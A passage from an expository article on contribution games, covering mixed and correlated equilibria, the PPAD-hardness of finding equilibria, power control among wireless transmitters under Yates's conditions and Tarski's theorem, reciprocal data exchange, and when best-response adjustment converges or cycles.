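Players can also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which chooses each action with some probability. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Procaccia and colleagues use this to show that their game always has a mixed equilibrium, since no player would spend more on records than reaching its target is worth, which leaves only finitely many sensible contributions.

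Suppose that a player in the ring gains 1 if its requirement is met and loses c, where 0 < c < 1, if it contributes. A player that contributes gets 1 − c for certain. A player that rests gets 1 if the player before it contributes, and 0 otherwise. A player is willing to randomise only if contributing and resting give it the same expected payoff, so in such an equilibrium the player before it must contribute with probability 1 − c.

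The only equilibrium is for all three players to contribute with this probability. If one player's probability were different, the next player would strictly prefer either contributing or resting, the one after that would strictly prefer the opposite, and so on around the ring. All three would then be playing pure strategies, but the ring has no pure-strategy equilibrium.

A player misses its requirement when neither it nor the player before it contributes, which happens with probability c². With c = 0.3, each player contributes 70% of the time and misses its requirement 9% of the time. At least one of the three misses its requirement in about 22% of cases. The expected total contribution is 2.1 units, although two units are enough for all three players. Each player's average payoff is 0.7, the same as it would get by always contributing, so the players gain nothing from being in the ring.

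The equilibrium therefore exists only because players with payoffs will accept some risk of going without. A player who must meet the requirement for certain would not randomise in this way. The same probabilities form a stable profile of the divisible ring if each player requires an expected accuracy of 0.955 instead of 1. Higher stakes reduce the risk but do not remove it. If meeting the requirement were worth 100 times the cost of a unit, a player would go without once in 10,000 times, but everyone would contribute 99% of the time, saving almost nothing.

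The equilibrium also lasts only until the players see what the others did. The draw always produces one of the eight profiles, and in each of them at least one player wants to change their contribution.

An organiser can do better by picking two of the three players at random and telling each player only whether to contribute. Two units are always enough for everyone. A player told to contribute knows only that there is an even chance that the player before it is contributing too. If it must be certain of meeting its requirement, it has to obey. If it instead maximises its expected payoff, it gets 1 − c by obeying and ½ on average by not contributing, so it obeys as long as c is at most ½. With c = 0.3, each player's average payoff rises from 0.7 to 0.8, and every player's requirement is still met. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, and it fails if the players can compare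 instructions.

### Finding a mixed equilibrium

The ring's mixed equilibrium can be found with one line of algebra, but Papadimitriou and Peng prove that finding one in a general directed network is PPAD-hard. Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD for problems in which a solution certainly exists and the difficulty is finding it. The standard example is a huge collection of points joined into separate paths. A simple rule gives the points before and after any point, and we know one point where a path begins. That path must end somewhere, and the task is to find the end of any path or the beginning of another. Following the known path one step at a time works, but may take too long to be practical.

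PPAD contains every problem that can be rewritten in this form, including finding approximate Brouwer fixed points and Nash equilibria. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. No such method is known.

If each contributor can help only one other player, Deligkas and colleagues can find an equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the network. They first fix whom each player would help, then repeatedly pick a player whom nobody would help. That player must contribute, so the player it helps need not. Once no such player is left, only separate rings remain, and everyone in them contributes with probability 1 − c. When contributors can help two or more others, the problem is PPAD-hard again.

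Approximate equilibria are not much easier to find. Suppose players may choose any action whose expected payoff is within ε of the best available. Earlier results together implied that finding such an equilibrium is still PPAD-hard for ε below 1/48 when a unit costs half of what it is worth. Do Dinh and Hollender raised this limit to ½ and showed that for any cost c between 0 and 1, the problem is PPAD-hard whenever ε is smaller than both c and 1 − c.

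This limit cannot be improved. A player that contributes needlessly loses only c, so everyone contributing is an approximate equilibrium once ε reaches c. A player with no help would gain only 1 − c by contributing, so nobody contributing is an approximate equilibrium once ε reaches 1 − c. With c = 0.3, finding an equilibrium accurate to within 0.29 is as hard as any problem in PPAD, while one accurate to within 0.3 requires no calculation.

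## Games in which others' effort raises what each player needs

Economists call contributions strategic substitutes when each player's best response falls as the others contribute more, and strategic complements when it rises. The hospitals' records are substitutes, since one hospital can contribute fewer when the other contributes more. When two people are on separate phone calls in the same room, how loudly they speak is a complement, because each has to speak up when the other does.

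### Two transmitters

The standard example comes from mobile phone networks. Several base stations use the same radio channel, each to reach its own user, so every user also receives the signals meant for the others. A user can follow the call if the wanted signal is at least γ times as strong as the other signals and background noise combined.

*A Simple Distributed Autonomous Power Control Algorithm and its Convergence* (Foschini and Miljanic, 1993) studies a rule for setting transmitters' power. In every round, each transmitter resets its power to the level that would just reach its target ratio of signal to interference plus noise if the others kept their power unchanged. This is its best response, so each round applies the best-response map once. A transmitter doesn't need to know the others' power levels. If its ratio is 1.6 and its target is 2, it multiplies its power by 2/1.6.

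The proof that fixed points are stable profiles applies here unchanged, because it does not require that others' contributions help. At a fixed point, every transmitter reaches its target, and none can lower its power and still reach it.

Suppose that there are two transmitters, that a fifth of each one's power reaches the other's receiver, and that the noise is 0.1. Transmitter i then needs

pi ≥ γ(0.2pj + 0.1).

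With γ = 2, each transmitter's best response to the other's power pj is 0.2 + 0.4pj, and the only fixed point has both at 1/3. If both start at zero, their powers go to 0.2, 0.28 and 0.312, and each round reduces the distance to 1/3 to 0.4 times what it was.

| Target γ | Power needed alone | Stable power of each | Rounds from zero to within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 6 |
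| 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 21 |
| 4.9 | 0.49 | 24.5 | 228 |
| 5 | 0.5 | none | – |

At γ = 5, each transmitter's power would have to exceed the other's by 0.5, which is impossible. The transmitters can't both reach a higher target either, although each could reach it alone.

Self-sufficiency is much less useful here than it was for the hospitals. Help from others can only lower a player's best response, so the best-response map for the hospitals never left the box bounded by the amounts that players need alone. Interference can only raise a player's best response, so the map can leave that box. With γ = 2, for example, a transmitter needs 0.2 alone but 0.28 when the other transmits at 0.2, so the map leaves the box immediately.

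Any feasible profile can replace those amounts. If every player's power is at or below its level in a feasible profile, no player faces more interference than in that profile, so no player's best response exceeds that player's power in it. The best-response map therefore sends the box of profiles at or below the feasible one into itself, and Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point. In this game, then, a stable profile exists whenever a feasible one does. By contrast, the ring of three with whole units has feasible profiles but no stable one.

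### More than two transmitters

With any number of transmitters, the best responses are still linear, f(p) = b + Mp. Here bi is the power that transmitter i needs against noise alone, and Mij is how much more it needs for each unit of transmitter j's power. Starting from zero, repeated best responses give

b, then b + Mb, then b + Mb + M²b, and so on.

The first term overcomes the noise, and each later term overcomes the interference caused by the term before it. In the pair with γ = 2, the sum is 0.2 + 0.08 + 0.032 + ... = 1/3. With γ = 5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + ..., which grows without limit.

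The sum is finite exactly when the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. If M has no negative entries, the spectral radius is roughly the factor by which the terms grow or shrink per round in the long run. *Distributed power control over interference channels using ACK/NACK feedback* (Andreotti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2014) treats power control as a generalised Nash game in which each transmitter minimises its power subject to its own target. The paper gives the same condition for the targets to be feasible, and the game then has exactly one equilibrium, the fixed point of the best responses.

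For two transmitters, the spectral radius is √(M12M21), so the targets can be feasible even with one strong link if the other is weak enough. Suppose 0.8 of transmitter 2's power reaches receiver 1, but only 0.05 of transmitter 1's power reaches receiver 2. The geometric mean of 0.8 and 0.05 is again 0.2, so the targets are feasible for any γ below 5. With γ = 2, transmitter 1 must add 1.6 units for every unit that transmitter 2 adds, yet the powers settle at about 0.62 and 0.26.

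A quicker test is whether each transmitter would have to raise its power by less than one unit if all the others raised theirs by one unit. If so, a stable profile exists. Feyzmahdavian, Johansson and Charalambous (2012), in *Contractive Interference Functions and Rates of Convergence of Distributed Power Control Laws*, point out that this test can fail even when a stable profile exists. It fails in the lopsided example, where transmitter 1 would need 1.6 units.

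Each added transmitter makes the target harder to reach. If every transmitter leaks a fifth of its power into every other receiver, n transmitters can all reach the target only if 0.2γ(n − 1) is below 1. With γ = 2, two transmitters need a power of 1/3 each, three need 1 each, and four cannot all reach the target at any power.

Real transmitters also have a maximum power. Fasoulakis, Tsiropoulou and Papavassiliou (2018), in *A New Theoretical Evaluation Framework for Satisfaction Equilibria in Wireless Networks*, solve the two-transmitter game exactly, and their formula for the least-power profile that satisfies both gives 1/3 each in the example above. But their existence condition depends only on the targets and the leakage, not on the power limit in their model. If the limit were 1, a target of 4 would meet their condition but be unattainable, because each transmitter would need a power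 of 2.

If transmitters that cannot reach their target use full power, the best-response map always has a fixed point, but possibly one with no transmitter reaching its target. With a power limit of 1 and a target of γ = 6, both transmitters are at full power after two rounds, and each has a signal only 3.3 times as strong as the interference and noise. Either could have reached the target with a power of 0.6 if the other had switched off.

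### Yates's three conditions

Interference isn't always linear. For example, a phone may switch to whichever base station it can reach with the least power. Yates (1995), in *A framework for uplink power control in cellular radio systems*, covered several such systems with one theorem. It applies to any best-response map f that meets three conditions, which engineers now use to define a "standard interference function":

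- Positivity: every transmitter needs some power, whatever the others do, so f(p) > 0.
- Monotonicity: if nobody lowers their power, nobody needs less, so p ≥ q implies f(p) ≥ f(q).
- Scalability: if everyone multiplies their power by some α > 1, everyone needs less than α times as much as before, so f(αp) < αf(p).

Linear interference satisfies the third condition because the noise stays the same when the powers grow. Choosing among base stations also satisfies it, because each station would require less than α times as much power, and so would the one that needs the least. Boche and Schubert (2010), in *A Unifying Approach to Interference Modeling for Wireless Networks*, list further cases, such as receivers with several antennas that adapt to suppress unwanted signals.

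Yates proved that if such a map has a fixed point, it has only one, and repeated best responses reach it from any starting point. Uniqueness takes a few lines. Suppose that p and q were different fixed points, and that some transmitter had more power in q than in p. Let α be the largest ratio qi/pi, and let i be a transmitter with that ratio. Then α > 1 and q ≤ αp, so

qi = fi(q) ≤ fi(αp) < αfi(p) = αpi = qi,

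which is impossible. If instead no transmitter had more power in q, some transmitter would have more in p, and the same argument works with p and q swapped.

The example of two people on the phone shows what scalability adds. Each person's best response is the larger of 1 and the other's volume. If both volumes rise from 2 to 4, the volume each person needs exactly doubles, which breaks the third condition. Any shared volume of 1 or more is stable. If each person instead needed a volume of 0.1 plus nine-tenths of the other's, the condition would hold, and only a shared volume of 1 would be stable.

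The theorem's three conditions do not guarantee that a fixed point exists. Feyzmahdavian and colleagues give the example f(p) = 2p + 1, which meets all three but has no fixed point because 2p + 1 is larger than p for every p ≥ 0. They also prove that, under these conditions, a fixed point exists if at least one profile is feasible.

Yates's theorem also guarantees convergence when transmitters update at different times using old measurements. For linear interference with feasible targets, Feyzmahdavian and colleagues show that if the measurements are at most D rounds old, the guaranteed time to come within a given distance of the fixed point grows by a factor of at most D + 1.

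Interference may be hard to measure, because many wireless standards tell a transmitter only whether each packet of data arrived. Andreotti and colleagues had each transmitter estimate its interference from these yes-or-no reports and respond to the estimate. In simulated networks of four and six small cells, the signals reached their targets within 200 packets, at the same powers as with full information. They have no proof that the method always works.

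### Best responses that jump

Brouwer's theorem does not cover maps that jump. On the interval from 0 to 1, the map that sends everything below ½ to 1 and everything else to 0 has no fixed point, but the map that sends everything below ½ to 0 and everything else to 1 has two, at 0 and 1. A map of this interval into itself with no fixed point must start above the line y = x and end below it without touching it. A decreasing map can do this by jumping down across the line, but a map that never decreases can only jump up, so it always has a fixed point.

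Alfred Tarski proved the general result, published in 1955. If a map sends a box into itself and never falls when its inputs rise, it has a fixed point, even if it has jumps. It has a least fixed point, at or below all the others in every coordinate, and a greatest one.

In a contribution game with rising responses, the proof identifies this profile. Assume that a player's own contribution never hurts it. A profile x is then feasible exactly when f(x) ≤ x, meaning that everyone contributes at least their best response. If some feasible profile exists, let u be the profile in which each player contributes the lowest amount it contributes in any feasible profile, or the greatest lower bound of those amounts if there is no lowest.

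- For every feasible x, u ≤ x, so f(u) ≤ f(x) ≤ x. Since f(u) is at or below every feasible profile, f(u) ≤ u, and u is itself feasible.
- Applying f to both sides gives f(f(u)) ≤ f(u), so f(u) is feasible too. Nobody contributes less in a feasible profile than in u, so u ≤ f(u).

Hence f(u) = u. The least fixed point is also the least feasible profile, so each player contributes no more there than in any other profile that meets all the requirements. No player has to contribute more so that others can contribute less, whereas some neighbours had to pay more for the footbridge so that others could save.

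At the least fixed point, no group of players can lower their contributions together and still meet their requirements. If some did, the others would face less interference and would still meet theirs, so the new profile would be feasible and lie below the least one, a contradiction. Only the least fixed point has this property. The two people on the phone are at a stable profile at volume 2, but they can both lower their volume and still meet their requirements.

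Tarski's theorem matters in practice because many transmitters can use only certain power levels. Wu and Bertsekas (2020), in *Distributed Power Control Algorithms for Wireless Networks*, start every user at the lowest level, then repeatedly pick one that misses its signal target and raise it to the lowest level that meets the target. No user goes above its level in the least feasible profile. Every move is upwards, so the number of moves is at most the total number of levels across all users. The procedure ends either at the least feasible profile or with a user for whom no level is enough, which proves that the targets are infeasible. A variant raises the user one level at a time, which requires only knowing whether the user's signal is good enough.

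If the two transmitters have γ = 2 and can set power only in steps of 0.1, the first goes to 0.2 and the second to 0.3. The first now needs 0.32, so it goes to 0.4, and the second needs 0.36, so it also goes to 0.4. Neither then wants to change. The players in the ring of three also contribute in whole steps, but they cycle because each cuts its contribution when the player before it contributes.

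Restricting power to discrete steps can create several stable outcomes, because rounding up breaks scalability. With γ = 4, the best response is 0.4 + 0.8pj, and without steps the only stable power is 2. With steps of 0.1, it is stable for both transmitters to use 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 or 2.4. At 2.4, for example, each needs 2.32 and so cannot drop to 2.3. The outcome reached depends on the starting point, and starting from the lowest power leads to 2.0.

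When a user joins, the others can only need more power, so Wu and Bertsekas continue from the current levels. When a user leaves, the current levels may be too high, and a procedure that only raises power would never correct them. Wu and Bertsekas therefore first run a second procedure that lowers the levels to a suitable starting point.

### Reciprocal data exchange

Data sharing normally produces falling responses, and with them the temptation to free ride. Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026), in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, change the sharing rule so that responses rise in one sense. Participants do not pool their data. Each pair swaps equal amounts, as many records as the one with fewer has collected. If participant i collects xi records, it ends up with

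ti = xi + Σj≠i min(xi, xj).

If two hospitals that need totals of 10 and 8 units pooled interchangeable records, the only stable profile would be (10, 0), in which the first hospital collects everything. Under the exchange rule, the only stable profile is (6, 4). The first hospital collects 6 units and receives 4, and the second collects 4 and receives 4. The second hospital can no longer rely entirely on the first, because it receives only as much as it gives.

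Players still collect less when others collect more. Hakim and colleagues describe a participant that wants 10 records in total. It collects 10 if its partner collects none, but only 5 if its partner collects 5. Responses rise when the players' choices are measured by their final totals.

In this model, participants have no fixed requirement. Each weighs the benefit of its total, which has diminishing returns, against a constant cost per record collected. A participant that collects one more record also receives one from everyone who has collected more than it has, so with three such partners it gains four records. When the others aim for higher totals, more of them are ahead of any given participant, and each record it collects brings in more data. Its best total therefore never falls when theirs rise. A hospital with a fixed requirement is the borderline case, because its best total stays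 constant.

Suppose that each of two participants gets a benefit of 2√t from t units, minus 1 for each unit they collect. Alone, each would collect 1 unit and get a payoff of 1. If they pooled everything, they would collect only 1 unit in total, and if each collected half of it, each would get 1.5. Under the exchange rule, any outcome in which both collect the same amount between ½ and 2 is an equilibrium. At ½ each gets 1.5, as with pooling, and at 2 each gets 4 − 2 = 2.

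Hakim and colleagues prove that every participant likes the largest equilibrium at least as much as any other. Transmitters do best at the smallest equilibrium instead, because they are harmed by each other's power, whereas participants benefit from each other's data. Under the exchange rule, no other profile, whether or not it is an equilibrium, makes one participant better off than at the largest equilibrium without making another worse off.

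They find it by computing the highest total the whole group would be willing to reach together. The participant who would stop first sets the limit, so the algorithm fixes that participant's total and repeats the calculation for the rest. An organiser could run this on the participants' own reports of their costs and benefits, but would need some power to enforce the amounts. Suppose the two hospitals above reported their needs and the organiser only recommended amounts. The first hospital could claim to need nothing, so that the organiser asked the second to collect 8. The first could then collect 5, receive 5 in exchange and have its 10 units while collecting one unit less than before. This fails if the organiser excludes anyone who collects less than the assigned amount and gives no credit for more, since a hospital assigned nothing would then receive nothing.

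The result depends on every player being able to trade with every other. Suppose that hospital B needs 10 units and can trade with hospitals A and C, but A and C cannot trade. If A collects 5 and C collects nothing, B collects 5, and A receives 5 from B. If C starts collecting 5, B needs to collect only 3⅓, and A receives only 3⅓ from B. C's extra effort therefore hurts A. This could not happen if A and C could trade, because A would gain more from C than it lost from B.

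Responses can also stop rising when participants collect whole records, even when measured by totals. Tarski's theorem still applies if responses jump, but not if they fall. In both cases, adapted versions of the algorithm still find an equilibrium, and no other profile makes one participant better off without making another worse off. But there may no longer be a single equilibrium that everyone prefers.

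## How many stable profiles there are, and whether adjustment reaches one

In a stable profile of a contribution game, nobody can cut their contribution and still meet their requirement. A stable profile is also attracting if repeated best responses lead the players back to it after a small disturbance. A stable profile need not be attracting, just as a marble balanced on top of a ball stays put if nobody touches it but doesn't roll back after a push.

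Suppose two programmers test a shared piece of software, and each learns more from the other's tests than from their own, because people overlook their own mistakes. Each needs θi + 1.5θj ≥ 1. The profile (0.4, 0.4) is stable, since each programmer gets exactly 1. But if programmer 1 contributes 0.42, programmer 2 needs to contribute only 0.37. Programmer 1 then needs to contribute 0.445, and programmer 2 needs 0.3325. Each response is 1.5 times as far from 0.4 as the one before, until programmer 1 contributes 1 and programmer 2 contributes nothing. This profile, (1, 0), is also stable, and it is attracting. If programmer 1 drops to 0.9, programmer 2 still gets 1.35 and has no reason to contribute, so programmer 1 goes back to 1.

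### Counting stable profiles when benefits are linear

If u(θ) = Wθ and every player's own weight is positive, a profile is stable exactly when, for every player i,

- θi ≥ 0 and (Wθ)i ≥ μi;
- θi = 0 if (Wθ)i > μi.

In a stable profile, each player's contribution and its surplus over the required benefit are both non-negative, and at least one of them is zero, because a contributor with a surplus could contribute a little less and still have the benefit it needs. Finding such a profile is a linear complementarity problem.

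One way to find every solution is to guess who contributes. The contributors' requirements must hold exactly, which gives one equation per contributor. If the solution has no negative contributions and everyone else's requirement is met, the profile is stable. For two players who each need θi + wθj ≥ 1, this gives:

| Weight w of the other's contribution | Stable profiles |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | (2/3, 2/3) |
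| 1 | every split of one unit, (a, 1 − a) |
| 3/2 | (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) |

The number of stable profiles can grow exponentially with the number of players. If k players all help each other with the same weight w > 1, any nonempty set of a players can be the contributors, each giving 1/(1 + (a − 1)w). Each of the others then gets aw/(1 + (a − 1)w), which is more than 1. So there are 2^k − 1 stable profiles, or 1,023 for ten players.

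There is exactly one stable profile for every choice of requirements if and only if W is a P-matrix. W is a P-matrix if, for any group of players, the matrix formed by their rows and columns of W has a positive determinant. For two players with own weights of 1, the condition is W12W21 < 1.

To see why a P-matrix rules out a second stable profile, suppose that θ and φ are both stable, with surpluses s and t. Since θisi = 0 and φiti = 0,

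(θi − φi)(si − ti) = −θiti − φisi ≤ 0 for every i.

Let d = θ − φ. The difference in surpluses is Wd, so di(Wd)i ≤ 0 for every player. But W is a P-matrix, so any nonzero d would make at least one of these products positive. Hence d = 0, and the two profiles are the same.

A game can fail this condition and still have a single stable profile for some requirements. Suppose player 1 weights player 2's contribution by 4, and player 2 weights player 1's by 1/2. The product of the weights is 2, so W is not a P-matrix. If both players require 1, the only stable profile is (0, 1). If player 1 still requires 1 but player 2 requires only 0.4, the stable profiles are (1, 0), (0, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.1).

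### When the stable profiles form a convex set

Blum and colleagues study linear games in which W is symmetric and positive semidefinite, meaning that xᵀWx is never negative for any vector x. They show that the stable profiles of these games form a convex set, so any average of two stable profiles is also stable. In a feasible profile, each product of a contribution and a surplus is at least zero. These products sum to θᵀWθ − μᵀθ, so a feasible profile is stable exactly when this sum is at most zero. That condition is convex when W is positive semidefinite, so standard methods can find the stable profile with the smallest total contribution.

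By the argument in the last proof, if θ and φ are both stable, then dᵀWd ≤ 0, which for such a matrix implies Wd = 0. So every player gets the same benefit in all stable profiles, and the profiles differ only in how much each player contributes. If everyone has the same requirement, the total contribution is the same too.

Blum and colleagues' main example, in which players earn rewards for every case that anyone samples, automatically meets this condition. If Q lists how common each type of case is for each player, then W = QQᵀ, and xᵀQQᵀx is a sum of squares. Two players in this model can never each find the other's records more useful than their own, so the programmers' three isolated profiles cannot arise.

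With accuracy, an average of stable profiles need not be stable. In the earlier example of two players with the same two types of case, both always have the same accuracy, so every profile that gives them exactly 3/4 is stable. These profiles form a curve through the three already found. Because the curve bends, averages of its points can lie off it. At (1/2, 1/2), for example, each player's accuracy is only about 0.72.

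### Mutual links and the lowest eigenvalue

Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, study the network game from the block of flats, where linked players respond with max(0, 1 − δ × the neighbours' total). If G is the table with a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere, this is the linear game with W = I + δG and requirements of 1. They prove that there is a unique equilibrium if

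|λmin(G)| < 1/δ,

where λmin(G) is the lowest eigenvalue of G. This is the condition for W to be positive definite, which makes it a P-matrix.

The lowest eigenvalue, λmin(G), measures how strongly a network can amplify a disturbance in which some players contribute more and others less. Each player is assigned a real number, so that the squares add up to 1, and the numbers at the two ends of each link are multiplied. λmin(G) is twice the lowest possible sum of these products. It is most negative when the players can split into two camps with many links between them and few within them.

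Two networks of six players have different thresholds for a unique equilibrium, although everyone in both has three neighbours. In both, it is always an equilibrium for everyone to contribute 1/(1 + 3δ). In the first network, the players form two groups of three, and each player is linked to everyone in the other group. The lowest eigenvalue is −3, so the equilibrium is unique when δ < 1/3. The second network is a prism, made of two triangles with each corner of one linked to a different corner of the other. Its lowest eigenvalue is −2, so the equilibrium is unique when δ < 1/2.

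With δ = 0.4, everyone contributes about 0.45 in the equal profile. If each member of one camp adds a little, each member of the other cuts 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 times as much, and the first camp then adds 1.44 times the original amount. The disturbance grows until each member of one camp contributes 1 and the other camp contributes nothing. In the prism, the disturbance dies out because a player's neighbours are partly linked to each other and share the adjustment.

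The condition is necessary for uniqueness when every player has the same number of neighbours, but not in general. In a star with a centre and three outer players, λmin is about −1.73, so the theorem guarantees uniqueness only for δ below about 0.58. But the game has just one equilibrium for every δ < 1. When 1/3 ≤ δ < 1, the centre contributes nothing and each outer player contributes 1.

Bramoullé and colleagues also determine which equilibria are attracting when everyone adjusts continuously towards their best response. If every non-contributor gets strictly more than it needs, the equilibrium is attracting exactly when |λmin| < 1/δ for the network that remains after removing the non-contributors. An equilibrium with a single contributor always meets this condition, because the remaining network has no links. If the whole network fails the condition, every attracting equilibrium has at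 least one non-contributor.

Even when the players are identical and identically placed, the symmetric equilibrium may be one that the group would quickly leave, so studying only that equilibrium, as economists often do for convenience, can be misleading. *A Variational Approach to Network Games* (Melo, 2018) extends the link between uniqueness and the lowest eigenvalue to games with more general payoffs, where uniqueness also depends on how sharply returns diminish.

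### Moving together and moving in turn

A unique stable profile can still be hard to reach. Suppose four players each need their own contribution plus half the others' total to be at least 1. The network's lowest eigenvalue is −1 and δ is ½, so the only stable profile is the one in which each player contributes 0.4.

If everyone starts at zero and all respond at once, each contributes 1. Each then gets 1.5 from the others and drops to zero, and the cycle repeats forever. Contributions don't settle at the equilibrium of 0.4 even if they start close to it, because if everyone contributes ε too much, everyone responds by contributing 1.5ε too little.

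If the players instead take turns, each responding to the others' latest contributions, they converge:

| After round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The explanation is the function that proved existence for linear games with mutual help,

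F(θ) = ½ Σi Σj Wijθiθj − Σi μiθi.

Suppose own weights are 1 and player i moves from x to its best response b. F then falls by exactly ½(x − b)² if b is positive, and by at least that much if b is zero. Since F cannot fall without limit, the moves must shrink towards zero, and the players approach the set of stable profiles.

A function that every individual improvement lowers in this way is called a potential (many economists flip the sign, so that improvements raise it). For the four players, F is 0 when nobody contributes and −0.8 at the stable profile. If one player moves from 0 to 1, F falls to −0.5. Each player would gain by making that move alone, but if all four make it at once, they overshoot the stable profile and F rises to 1.

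In Blum and colleagues' linear model of data pooling, W is always symmetric, so hospitals that revise their contributions one at a time will approach a stable profile from any starting point, even if there are many.

*Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (Bayer, Kozics and Szőke, 2021) shows that, with mutual and equal links, adjustments cannot cycle as long as each move reduces the player's distance from its best response by at least some fixed proportion. Players therefore don't need to calculate their best responses exactly, and they may even overshoot. This fits the formula for F, which depends on the squared distance, not its direction.

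Bayer and colleagues also show that some networks with unequal links have a potential after a change of units. Suppose player 1 gives player 2 a weight of 0.8 and player 2 gives player 1 a weight of 0.2. If we count each unit of player 2's contribution as two, both weights become 0.4. In larger groups, the inequalities have to be consistent. If the link between players 1 and 2 matters four times as much to player 1 as to player 2, and players 2 and 3 matter equally to each other, then the link between players 1 and 3 must matter four times as much to player 1 as to player 3.

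### Taking turns can still lead to cycles

Games with one-way links have no such potential. In the divisible ring of three with a required accuracy of 0.98, everyone contributes 0.8 in the only stable profile. Suppose the players start at zero and move in turn. Player 1 contributes 0.96, which is enough for player 2 to contribute nothing. Player 3 then has to contribute 0.96, so player 1 drops to 0. Player 2 now contributes 0.96, player 3 drops to 0, and player 1 goes back up to 0.96, after which the same six moves repeat forever.

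Starting near the stable profile doesn't help the players reach it. If players 1 and 2 contribute 0.8 and player 3 contributes 0.79, the contributions switch between 0.79 and about 0.81 without getting any closer to 0.8. Let yᵢ = 1 − θᵢ. Each best response sets yᵢ = 0.04/yᵢ₋₁, so if the previous player's y is 0.2 multiplied by 1.05, the next player's is 0.2 divided by 1.05. Each move therefore passes on the proportional error without reducing it, whatever the order of the moves. The players can reach the stable profile only if one of them contributes exactly 0.8.

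Adjustment can also fail to converge on a ring with linear benefits. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks*, study three players who each need one unit in total from themselves and the player before them. The only equilibrium is for each to contribute half a unit. If player 3 starts at 0.6 and the players move in turn, their contributions alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 forever. Huang and colleagues prove that in networks with one-way links, an equilibrium can be attracting only if each player contributes either the full amount or nothing.

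Cycles can also arise between two players if player 2's contribution helps player 1 but player 1's contribution harms player 2. Suppose player 1 needs θ1 + 1.5θ2 ≥ 1, while player 2 needs θ2 ≥ 0.1 + 1.5θ1 because player 1's activity creates noise that player 2 has to overcome. There is a stable profile at about (0.26, 0.49). But if player 1 starts at 0, player 2 contributes 0.1, player 1 responds with 0.85, player 2 responds with 1.375, and player 1 goes back to 0.

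Players who move only part of the way to their best responses can settle even when taking turns fails. If all three players in the accuracy ring move halfway, a small disturbance from 0.8 shrinks by about 13% per round. The four players who swung between 0 and 1 also settle near 0.4 if each moves less than four-fifths of the way. Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, find the same effect in a group of three who need a total of one unit. When all three move at once, they settle only if each closes less than two-thirds of the gap to its best response.

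The same profiles are stable however people adjust, but whether a stable profile is attracting, meaning that it would survive a disturbance, depends on who moves when and how far.

### A condition that secures both

If the best-response map is a contraction, there is exactly one stable profile and adjustment converges to it. The map is a contraction if there is a number q < 1 such that whenever no contribution changes by more than D, no best response changes by more than qD.

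If the contributions at two fixed points differ by at most D, the best responses to them differ by at most qD. The best responses at a fixed point are the contributions themselves, so the contributions also differ by at most qD. Since q < 1, repeating this argument shows that the two fixed points are identical. By the same reasoning, each round of best responses reduces the largest distance from the fixed point to at most q times its previous value, whether everyone moves at once or they take turns.

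When benefits are linear and each player's weight on its own contribution is 1, the condition holds if every player's weights on the others add up to less than 1. For the two hospitals, q is ½. Starting from (1, 1), they move to 1/2 each, then 3/4, then 5/8, halving the distance to 2/3 each time. In Blum and colleagues' more general setting, a player's benefit rises at a rate of at most c1 with another player's contribution and at least c2 with its own, and it is enough that (k − 1)c1/c2 < 1. The condition is harder to meet in larger groups. Four players who put weight ½ on each other fail it, because each one's weights on the others add up to 1.5.

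A change of units can help here too. Suppose player 1 gives player 2 a weight of 1.6, and player 2 gives player 1 a weight of 0.1. The 1.6 fails the test, but if we measure player 1's contribution in units four times as large, both weights become 0.4. Bayer and colleagues prove that such a change exists exactly when the table of weights on others, with all minus signs removed, has a spectral radius below 1. The same measure determines whether transmitters can all reach their targets.

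Adjustment always reaches a stable profile in networks without cycles. In a line of towns along a river, for example, the town furthest upstream depends on nobody, so it settles after its first move. The next town settles once the first has, and so on down the river, however large the weights are.

Without such a condition, no adjustment rule is likely to reach an equilibrium quickly in every network. Papadimitriou and Peng prove that finding one can be PPAD-hard even when contributions are divisible, in a game where a player benefits only from the largest contribution within its reach.

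### Which network profiles attract

Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, introduced the version of the network game in which a neighbour's contribution is worth as much as one's own. In this version, every network has an equilibrium in which the players in a maximal independent set contribute the full amount and the rest contribute nothing, as when contributions come in whole units.

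Many networks have several of these equilibria. Suppose three neighbours live in a row and share tools, and each needs one unit in total from their own house and the houses next door. There are two stable profiles. Either the middle neighbour contributes one unit and the others nothing, or each end neighbour contributes one unit and the middle one nothing.

If the middle neighbour is the only contributor and drops to 0.99, each end neighbour adds 0.01. The middle neighbour now gets 0.02 from them and cuts to 0.98. The ends then contribute 0.02 each, and the gap keeps doubling until the middle neighbour contributes nothing and the ends contribute 1 each. If both ends then drop to 0.9, the middle neighbour still has access to 1.8 units and stays at zero, so the ends return to 1. The profile that adjustment returns to uses twice as many tools as the one it moves away from.

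Bervoets and Faure restate Bramoullé and Kranton's general result that an isolated equilibrium (one with no others arbitrarily close to it) is attracting exactly when every player contributes the full amount or nothing and every non-contributor has at least two contributing neighbours. If one contributor cuts its contribution, the non-contributors still have enough, so none of them starts contributing.

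Many networks have no attracting equilibrium by this test. Two linked players who need a total of one unit can split it in any way, so none of their equilibria is isolated, and after a small disturbance they settle on a slightly different split. Bervoets and Faure found that at least 99.5% of the 11.7 million connected networks of ten players have a continuum of equilibria. They therefore ask whether a whole connected set of equilibria is attracting, meaning that players who start near the set end up in it.

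Their test uses only the equilibria in which everyone contributes fully or not at all. For each contributor, take the non-contributors linked to no other contributor. In an attracting set, these players must all be linked to each other. If they are, together they replace exactly what the contributor withholds. If two of them are not linked, each replaces the whole amount and the contributor gets back twice what it withheld, which is how the middle neighbour's small lapse grew.

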